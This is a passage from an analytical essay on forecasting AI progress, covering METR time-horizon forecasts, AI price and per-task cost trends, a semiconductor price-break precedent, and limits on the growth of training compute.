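Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 put more weight on the old trend than the example above. On January 14, 2026, Cotra published a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon on the blog Planned Obsolescence, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Reaching the median by December 31 from Opus 4.5's horizon on METR's older suite requires a doubling every 174 days, only slightly faster than the long-run rate. Reaching the 80th percentile requires a doubling every 132 days. Two weeks after Cotra's post, METR published almost exactly that rate for the period since 2023.

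Cotra's earlier record was a reason for caution. The forecasts Cotra registered in December 2024 for the end of 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 raised the top score from about 2% to 24% a week after the forecast.

The January forecast held for seven weeks, until METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, 1.9 times what a 174-day doubling time implied. Full intercept correction would multiply the year-end forecast by the same factor, raising it from 24 hours to 45. Because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide, a forecaster might reasonably correct by half the error (measured in doublings), which gives 33 hours.

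Cotra went much further, guessing over 100 hours in the March post on Planned Obsolescence that withdrew the forecast. Getting there from 12 hours in February would take a doubling every 108 days, so Cotra had raised both the level and the growth rate. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally and also relied on other evidence. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, although these tasks were unusually well specified.

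Cotra also doubted that growth would stay exponential for tasks this long. Most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks that a team can divide up, so AI agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to manage much larger projects by splitting them. Cotra expected this to work only partly, because people on a project also rely on a shared understanding of it that task lists don't capture.

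Given METR's November figures, the January median looks too low and the March guess too high. A 40-hour horizon growing at the reported rate would reach roughly 50 hours by the end of December. The fully corrected forecast of 45 hours is closest to that. Newer models could still change this result. Cotra's guess also concerned tasks like those in METR's older suite.

For the ECI, Cotra did use the recent rate. The record then was 154 and growing by 15.5 points a year, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 174, so that forecast was also too low, by about four months of progress. In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) checked Cotra's ten predictions about specific tasks and estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. AI was well ahead of expectations in mathematics, but no AI was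 close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra notes that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Many other forecasters made the same kind of error. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous year and a half with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months could have produced good forecasts.

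| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
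| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd attributes the slow forecasts largely to uncertainty about whether the trend had broken. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. The faster trend continued. Halfway is a reasonable central forecast for someone who thinks the two trends equally likely, but it will be wrong whichever one holds, so the interval around it has to include both. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the interval. The other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, predicted much slower progress than occurred.

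Todd's second mistake was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark more like a rise from 10% to 12%, when it is about the same size as one from 10% to 20%. On the scale underlying the ECI's S-shaped curve, the rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71, compared with 0.81 for 10% to 20% and 0.20 for 10% to 12%. A forecast that halves the gap between two trends therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or in capability. Todd reports better results after correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025.

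This collection is good evidence that many forecasts of benchmarks and revenue were too slow, but it doesn't measure how often AI forecasts are too slow in general. It includes forecasts from Todd's March 2025 article, the LEAP forecasting panel, a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, and the scenario *AI 2027*, among others. These aren't a random sample, and their errors aren't independent, because one burst of progress in reasoning models could explain most of them. However, AI progress has been only 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* described, and Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

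### Trends dropped too early

A forecaster who responded to the news of November 2024 by expecting little further progress would have abandoned the trend just as it was getting faster. That month, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and its rivals were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from training larger models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this as confirmation that large language models had reached diminishing returns. The jump on FrontierMath came the following month, and neither the ECI nor the time horizon slowed in 2025.

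The reports may well have been right about the gains from larger training runs, but it was a mistake to treat that one source of progress as the whole trend. Companies were already turning to reinforcement learning and to models that spend longer on each answer, and OpenAI had released its first reasoning models two months earlier. The measures showed no clear slowdown, so the case for a break in the trend rested on a cause whose effects hadn't yet appeared in the data.

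A similar argument misled some people in the opposite direction. ryan_greenblatt recalls reasonably compelling arguments that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs would bring very fast progress in 2025, possibly an 8-hour time horizon by August. The companies did scale up both, but METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released that month, at 2 hours and 18 minutes. Progress was faster than the historical rate but much slower than the arguments had suggested.

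Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* adopted the faster rate of tenfold growth a year but predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of companies' computing. In November METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. A forecaster who had switched early to the slower 196-day trend would have expected a horizon of 19 hours by then, about half of what METR found.

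## AI costs and prices

Claims that AI is getting cheaper, or more expensive, can refer to any of four quantities:

- the price of a fixed level of capability, meaning the least a customer has to pay for a model that reaches a given score
- the list price of the best model, which its developer sets per million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes)
- the cost per task, meaning the whole bill for one piece of work
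- the cost of the training run that produced the model

The price of a given level of AI performance can move very differently from the price of the best model. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of science questions fell about 300-fold in 21 months, while the list price of the best model has only roughly halved since GPT-4 came out.

### The price of a fixed capability

In 2025 Epoch AI measured how fast this price was falling on six benchmarks. For each target score, it kept every model that reached the score at a lower price than any earlier model that did. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices. It calculated each model's price by averaging its input and output prices, giving input three times the weight.

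The lowest price per million tokens for a model matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, was $37.50 in March 2023, $15 that November, and $6 in late February 2024. It fell to 50 cents a week later, 13 cents in May 2024, and 12 cents in December. The fitted trend line for the price falls about 40-fold a year.

Across all the benchmarks and target scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. That range is too wide to predict much, since a job that costs $1 million today could cost anywhere from about $12,000 to $1 in two years.

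A forecast based on this range is also hard to refute, because the price of reaching a particular score could go from falling 20-fold a year to falling 200-fold, a large break in the trend, and still stay within the range. Something similar may already have happened, because the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when Epoch AI used only prices from January 2024 onward.

Much of the spread probably comes from short, noisy records. The 900-fold figure rests on four prices within seven months, whereas the slowest trends, for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo, cover about a year and a half. The 21 trends also share only 36 distinct prices. Refitting the six GPQA prices above gives a 90% interval for the yearly decline of about 4-fold to 400-fold, which is almost as wide as the whole range across trends. Extending the fitted line by a year gives a 90% prediction interval with an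 upper limit of 32 cents. The last price was 12 cents, so a price that stayed flat for a year would still have been consistent with the trend.

Other measures give different rates again. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study by Erol and colleagues, which found that the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

In February 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance was falling "very roughly" 5-fold to 10-fold a year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. After allowing for the difference in token prices, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

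The new range lies almost entirely below the old one, but this isn't evidence that the decline slowed. The 2025 study excluded reasoning models because they use so many tokens that their price per token is misleading. Epoch AI now considers the study less than ideal evidence, partly because of this exclusion and partly because developers may have trained cheap models on material close to the benchmarks.

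The newer range implies that a result costing $1 today will cost 10 to 20 cents in a year, which is narrow enough to be useful. Because the estimate is so rough, a single benchmark slightly outside that range would be weak evidence of a break. A decline of less than threefold or more than 20-fold over a full year, on several benchmarks and with all tokens counted, would be a reasonable sign of one.

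Price trends should be measured over at least a year because prices fall in jumps. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that capability close to the best available had become two to three times cheaper in eight days. GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. At the usual rate, a drop that large would take five to seven months, so it was unusually fast for a single week but would be ordinary over a year.

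### The list price of the best model

GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives $8 and $40 for the newest model in the table. The last column shows the average of the two prices, using Epoch AI's weights.

| Model | Released | Input / output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 / $60 | $37.50 |
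| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 / $30 | $15.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | $15 / $75 | $30.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 / $15 | $7.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $3 / $15 | $6.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | First half of 2026 | $5 / $25 | $10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 / $50 | $20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $5 / $25 | $10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $10 / $50 | $20.00 |
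| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 / $50 | $20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 / $40 | $16.00 |

These prices only loosely form a range. In the summer of 2024, a forecaster could have used the first five models to set a range of $6 to $37.50. In 2025, OpenAI released one model above that range and then one below it. GPT-4.5 cost $75 for input and $150 for output (a weighted average of $93.75), and GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10 (a weighted average of $3.44). All six 2026 models are priced within the range.

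The 2026 prices look more stable than they are, because the six models share only three pairs of prices. Opus 5 costs the same as Opus 4.8 because Anthropic kept the price of its Opus line, so the two are closer to one observation than two. The best model's price doubled in June, when Anthropic introduced the Fable line above Opus, although the price of Opus didn't rise. A company can raise the best model's price this way at any time.

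A forecast for the next model should start from the current price of the same model line, with a wide margin. A single flagship priced outside $5 to $40 would be an outlier like those of 2025. The range would be broken if several companies kept their flagships outside it for two or three releases in a row.

The list price is also a poor guide to the price of a fixed capability. A decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year would have made GPT-4's capability between 360 and 4,600 times cheaper by November 2026, while the flagship price in the table fell by a factor of 2.3. Prices within a market tier fall slowly too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fall by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. These estimates don't account for improvements in capability within a tier, and today's mid-tier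 models are much more capable than those from 2023.

Changing the weights used to average prices can create a false break in the trend. AI agents read the same material many times, and developers charge much less for input that their systems have already stored (a "cache read"). Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives cache reads 70% of the weight, which puts the model's average price at $7.70 instead of $20. Adding that figure to the table above would show a fall of more than 60% caused only by the change in weights.

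### The cost of a task

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses and their price. If a model's output tokens are priced at $50 per million and it writes 20,000 for a task, the output costs $1. If its successor has the same price but writes 40,000 tokens for the same task, the output costs $2, but a chart of token prices shows no change.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the same input and output prices as Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the average cost per task on its Intelligence Index, which combines a collection of tests into one score, rose 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76. Both models ran at their highest effort setting, and Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens. The cost per task would have risen 64% if Anthropic hadn't cut the price of cache reads by three quarters at the same time.

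But the same release made a fixed capability cheaper. At its second-highest effort setting, Fable 5.1 scored 65 at $2.72 per task, while Fable 5 had scored 62 at $3.14. A customer could get a better result for 13% less, or pay 20% more for the best result available. Whether the release made AI cheaper therefore depends on whether the forecast was about the price of a fixed capability or the price of the best result available.

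Token prices can also overstate how much costs have risen. GPT-6 Astra's token prices are 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that Astra cost only about 60% more per task because it used fewer tokens. On a separate set of coding tasks, it used a third as many tokens as Sol and cost about 15% more. A model that uses fewer tokens than another can still cost more to run. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 completed the Intelligence Index with 48 million tokens for $1,498, while GPT-5.1 used 81 million and cost $859.

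The cost per task has no long-stable range yet. Artificial Analysis introduced its per-task measures in June 2026 and has changed the tasks several times since. It listed Fable 5.1's cost per task as $3.76 on September 1 and $7.63 on September 9, at the same effort setting and token prices. Between those dates, it switched to a newer version of a test of command-line work and replaced a banking test with one on automating business workflows. GPT-6 Astra's cost rose from $3.26 to $6.24 after later changes to the tasks. These jumps are much larger than the difference between one model and its successor, so a chart connecting the published figures would mostly show changes in the tests.

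A forecaster can look for a break by running each new flagship and its predecessor on the same tasks at comparable effort settings and recording the ratio of their costs. The ratios above are 1.2 for Fable 5.1 and 1.6 for GPT-6 Astra. Two ratios are too few to define a range, but a ratio of 3, or several in a row below 1, would be unlike either. Anthropic cut the prices of input, output and cache reads by 20% each for Fable 5.2, but the model would still cost more per task than Fable 5.1 if it used over 25% more tokens of every kind.

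### The cost of a training run

In 2024 Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. If the most expensive model cost $100 million to train, its counterpart three years later would cost $1.4 billion at the first rate and $4.3 billion at the second.

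The two figures don't establish that growth sped up, because they cover different periods and may count different costs. To test for a break, a forecaster would have to estimate every model's cost the same way and then compare the earlier years with the later ones.

The newer figure fits Epoch AI's other estimates. Training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (covered in "Training compute and compute ratios"), and the compute that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives growth in training costs of about 3.4 times a year.

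This calculation also shows that training costs can grow faster or slower even when computing grows at a constant rate. Epoch AI found that chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as companies bought a new generation of chips. If computing had grown steadily, costs would have risen quickly in the first period and more slowly in the second. A forecaster who saw only the costs might have mistaken the slowdown for a decision to spend less on training.

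A moderate slowdown in cost growth would be hard to detect. Over two years, costs grow about 12-fold at the newer rate of 3.5 times a year and 6-fold at the older rate, so an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two can't reliably distinguish them. A complete stop would be clear much sooner, because after one year the trend would overestimate costs by a factor of 3.5. Growth at the newer rate must end eventually, since it would turn a $1 billion training run into a $150 billion one in four years.

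### What happened to semiconductor prices

The best-documented precedent for a break in technology prices comes from computer chips. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2008), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, tested whether the decline in chip prices had changed pace, and then tried to find out why. They used price indexes that adjust for quality, so a chip that costs the same but does more counts as cheaper. These are the average yearly declines:

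| | All chips | Microprocessors | Memory chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | 22.5% (from 1975) | 30.0% (from 1988) | 28.4% (from 1975) |
| 1994 to 2001 | 47.1% | 63.1% | 48.3% |
| 2001 to 2004 | 28.2% | 40.5% | 11.1% |

Aizcorbe and colleagues used Bai and Perron's method, described in "Testing the past record for a break", and allowed up to two breaks. Because prices had a strong trend, they applied the method to the period-to-period change in log price, where a change in the trend's slope appears as a change in level.

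The evidence was strongest for microprocessors, with breaks in the second quarter of 1994 and the last quarter of 2001. The test statistic for any break was 40.3, against a 5% critical value of 8.0, and the statistic for a second break was 15.8, against 10.1. For memory chips, a break in late 1995 was significant at the 5% level, but one in late 2001 was significant only at the 10% level. The index for all chips had a single break, in 1995, also significant only at the 10% level. Memory prices swing widely with supply and demand, which may have hidden some of the change in their trend.

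The tests showed that the pace of price decline had changed, but not that technology had. To separate the two, Aizcorbe and colleagues split the price per transistor into two factors:

price per transistor = (price ÷ cost) × (cost per transistor).

The first factor is the markup, which rises and falls with the maker's profit margin. They calculated both factors from the accounts and chip shipments of Intel for microprocessors and Micron Technology for memory. For microprocessors, each factor contributed the following number of percentage points to the yearly change in price:

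| | 1988–1994 | 1994–2001 | 2001–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markup | +2.8 | −5.3 | +11.2 |
| Cost per transistor | −32.1 | −34.7 | −25.5 |
| Other quality improvements and interactions | −0.7 | −23.1 | −26.2 |
| Total change in price | −30.0 | −63.1 | −40.5 |

When microprocessor prices began falling faster in 1994, the trend in cost per transistor hardly changed. Most of the difference is in the third row, which also contains measurement error because it is a remainder. Aizcorbe and colleagues think much of it reflects better chip designs, such as built-in cache memory, and buyers who were willing to pay more for speed as the internet spread. Memory chip prices began falling faster both because Micron's markup went from rising to falling and because its cost per transistor fell almost twice as fast as before.

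Prices fell more slowly after 2001 largely because Intel's markup recovered from a low point, which accounts for 16.5 of the 22.6 points of the slowdown. But this result depends on the date of the break. If the second period ends in 2000 instead of 2001, the markup accounts for only 5 points, and slower cost reduction becomes the main cause.

Costs can also change for reasons other than technology, such as the scale of production or the mix of chips a company sells, so Aizcorbe and colleagues looked at how long the industry took to shrink the smallest features on a chip by 30%. The time was about three years until the early 1990s and about two years afterward, and it didn't lengthen again after 2001. Intel also gave them data on its most advanced chips, whose production cost per transistor fell steadily by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005.

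They concluded that technology sped up in the 1990s, though by less than prices suggested, and did not slow in 2001. A forecaster who read the second price break as a slowdown in technology would have been wrong, even though the break was statistically significant.

AI prices could mislead forecasters in the same way. In its 2025 study, Epoch AI thought that shrinking profit margins might explain some of the price decline, but found no clear evidence that they did. Better chips explain only a small part. If a fixed capability becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, and a dollar of chips buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, other causes must account for the remaining factor of 3.4 to 6.7. These include smaller models, more efficient software and lower margins. Outsiders would need to know the companies' costs to separate these causes. A sudden price cut soon after a competitor's release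 is more likely to reflect lower margins than a steady decline across many companies is.

The official US price index for chips later gave a different kind of false signal. World Economic Forum's *How fast are semiconductor prices falling?* (2015) recounts that the index fell rapidly until the mid-2000s and then very slowly. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel traced the problem for microprocessors to the way the index tracked each chip's price over time. Newswise reports that after 2006 Intel began to leave a chip's price almost unchanged for as long as it sold the chip. Customers still got more for their money by buying newer chips, but the index largely missed those gains. When Byrne and colleagues measured price relative to performance, they found that prices had kept falling fast. An AI price index that tracked each model's list price would have the same fault, since Claude Opus 5 costs the same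 per token as Opus 4.8.

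## Training compute and compute ratios

As the first section showed, a ratio drifts whenever its two parts grow at different rates. If the numerator grows fivefold a year and the denominator fourfold, the ratio rises by a quarter every year. At that rate, it takes 4.9 years (log 3 ÷ log 1.25) to cross a threefold range, such as 1 to 3. A ratio can therefore leave its historical range even if both underlying trends continue unchanged.

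To test a ratio for drift, a forecaster can fit a line to its natural logarithm. The slope is the difference between the two quantities' growth rates, which is 0.22 a year in this example. If each yearly value is off by about 30%, the slope from five values is typically 2.4 standard errors above zero, but with so few points it must be 3.2 above to be significant at the 5% level. A sixth value is usually enough (3.1, against a required 2.8), but by then the ratio has crossed the whole band. If good estimates of both growth rates already exist, the forecaster can detect the drift years earlier by dividing one by the other.

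Some ratios are stable because something pulls them back towards their average. Suppose the rent for a chip wanders unpredictably in both Europe and America. If it became much higher in one place, customers would switch to the other, which would bring the two rents back together. Economists call such quantities cointegrated, meaning that their ratio returns to a fixed level even though neither quantity does. The test compares each year's change in the logarithm of the ratio with how far the ratio was from its average the year before. If a ratio 20% above its average tends to be only 10% above a year later, half the gap closes each year.

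A ratio that follows a random walk can also appear to return to its average, so this test requires stronger evidence than usual. With 25 observations, the estimated pull toward the average must be about 3.0 standard errors from zero instead of 1.7. Even a ratio that really does close half the distance to its average each year would need about 25 yearly observations to have a 50% chance of passing. The compute ratios below have far fewer, so trusting one depends mainly on knowing what keeps it stable.

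### Revised estimates of training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* put its doubling time since 2012 at 3.4 months, which is more than tenfold growth a year. That estimate used only 15 systems. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 and found three trends:

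| Systems | Number | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold |
| Regular-scale, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Large-scale, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |

The large-scale trend began with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at about a hundred times the compute of the regular trend. Fitting a single line from the small systems of 2012 to the AlphaGo programs of 2017 makes that jump look like faster growth, which is probably why OpenAI's estimate was so high. Alex Lyzhov later made the opposite mistake, concluding that growth had stalled because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. OpenAI's rate implied more than 500 times as much, but AlphaGo Zero was an unusually high starting point for the comparison.

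The three-trend account depends on a division that Sevilla and colleagues weren't confident in. They first picked the large-scale systems by intuition and justified the choice afterward. When they looked only at record-setting models, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015.

In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates and recommended using a growth rate of four to five times a year. All these rates can be checked against GPT-4. The table shows the compute each rate predicts for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations in May 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

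| Growth rate | Forecast for GPT-4 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 3.4-month doubling | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 14 times too high |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale trend | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 6 times too low |
| Epoch AI, fourfold | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 30% too low |
| Epoch AI, fivefold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 35% too high |

Epoch AI fitted its rates to data that included GPT-4, which gives them an advantage here. Using only models from before GPT-3, it found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold a year for those at the frontier. A forecaster in 2020 would therefore have expected between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that contains the right answer but spans a factor of nearly nine.

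Epoch AI also found strong evidence that compute growth slowed around 2018 among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out. A line with this slowdown had a BIC 21 points lower than a straight line, compared with 3.5 points for the bend in the ECI. Growth after the break was 4.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3-fold.

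### The latest value and the missing data

As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval for annual growth is fourfold to sixfold.

This growth rate is less current than it looks, because Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models from after early 2025. In July 2026 the largest known training run was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Fivefold annual growth would have raised the record to 2.5 × 10²⁷ by then. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have trained models with more compute without publishing enough to estimate how much they used. A rate fitted to data since 2020 hardly changes when there are few new observations, so its recent stability is not evidence that the trend has continued.

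Other measures can partly fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about fourfold growth a year. The record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You found that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year. Given all three measures, a complete stop in the growth of training compute is unlikely. However, they measure what a company could use, so they track the size of its largest training run only if that run's share of the total stays constant.

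### Limits that come before the data

Forecasters can sometimes tell that a growth rate must end even before an observation falls outside its historical range. They could have done so using OpenAI's 2018 article. OpenAI estimated that the largest training runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. Starting from $5 million, if compute grew tenfold a year and a dollar bought 30% more of it each year, the hardware for one run would cost 7.7 times as much every year and reach $1 trillion in 2024. Starting from $50 million would bring the date forward by only 13 months, because costs grow so fast, so a rough estimate of the limit is enough.

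OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it a mistake to be confident that it would end soon. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extended the same 3.4-month doubling time and concluded that this growth was unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun. The GPT-4 comparison shows that the frontier was by then growing much more slowly than at OpenAI's rate.

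The current fivefold rate faces several limits too:

- **Time.** Training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier models will reach that length around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth to longer runs, which would imply a larger fall, to 2.9-fold.
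- **Chips.** OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share reaches 100% in 5.6 years. The computing power of newly sold chips has been growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the world total slows to that rate, the two companies run out of room in 3.4 years.
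- **Power.** OpenAI's data centers tripled their power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts. The company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, growth would slow to 2.5-fold a year. Sites this large take about two years to build, so a forecaster can see much of the next two years' supply in advance.
- **Money.** Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, quadrupling compute every year would mean multiplying that spending by 2.7 even as chips improve. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world economy.

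Funding does not yet limit the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending at five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, but concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. A forecaster could reasonably keep assuming fivefold growth for the next year and assume slower growth from 2028 on.

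### A training run against a budget

The cost of one run shows when such a limit would start to matter. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 = $390 million.

If the three errors are independent, the 80% interval is about $200 million to $750 million. At Epoch AI's cost growth of 3.5-fold a year, the 2026 counterpart of this 2024 run would cost $4.8 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, about three times its 2025 spending. The table compares the run with two possible budgets after 2026. One keeps tripling every year, and the other grows 70% a year, like capital spending at the largest cloud companies.

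| Year | Cost of the run | Share of a budget that triples | Share of a budget that grows 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $4.8 billion | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | $17 billion | 11% | 20% |
| 2028 | $59 billion | 13% | 41% |
| 2029 | $206 billion | 15% | 84% |
| 2030 | $720 billion | 18% | 172% |

With the slower budget, the trend becomes impossible in 2030. It would probably end around 2028, because the same budget also has to pay for experiments and serving users. The tripling budget would sustain the trend, but it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029, more than the whole industry's capital spending in 2026. If the starting cost were twice as high, the budget would fall short about a year earlier.

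This forecast depends mostly on which cost trend is right. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that costs grow 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. At 2.4-fold growth, the run would take only 18% of even the slower-growing budget in 2030.

### Training tokens per parameter

In its 2022 Chinchilla study, DeepMind asked how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. A developer can use that compute for more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or for more training text. DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in proportion to each other. It trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per parameter.

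The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter came from an optimization problem, and developers had never kept to it over a long period. It minimizes the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance but ignores the compute needed to serve users. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and generating text takes about two. Suppose a model half Chinchilla's size could match it after training on 2.6 times as many tokens. Its ratio would be 104, and training it would take 30% more compute, but it would use half as much to generate each token. The smaller model would use less compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users.

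Developers responded to that incentive. In 2024, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Its largest version that year, with 405 billion parameters, had about 39 tokens per parameter. Data on closed frontier models is thin because the ratio is known only when developers publish both parameter and token counts, but a ratio more than 90 times its supposed value doesn't need a statistical test. DeepMind's result can still be right for someone who cares only about training cost. A forecaster predicting the ratio for a new model should start from how heavily the developer expects people to use it.

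### How companies divide their compute

A company splits its compute between experiments, final training runs and serving users. Public figures usually combine the first two as research and development (R&D). Epoch AI has estimates for OpenAI and for three other companies:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
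| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Each of these four data points comes from a different company, so no company has a history to test for a break. A reader could easily mistake the difference between OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 for a shift toward serving users. The R&D share also depends on which compute is counted. OpenAI's figure leaves out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. If that added 25% to OpenAI's total, the R&D share would fall from 74% to 59%, about the same as Anthropic's.

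Final training runs account for a small part of R&D compute spending. GPT-4.5's run cost an estimated $390 million, or 8% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and the upper end of the estimate's interval is only 15%. GPT-4o and the other models released around that time cost much less to train, so most of the money must have gone to experiments and unreleased models. A company can therefore make its largest run several times bigger without increasing its budget, by running fewer experiments, or double its budget without training a larger model.

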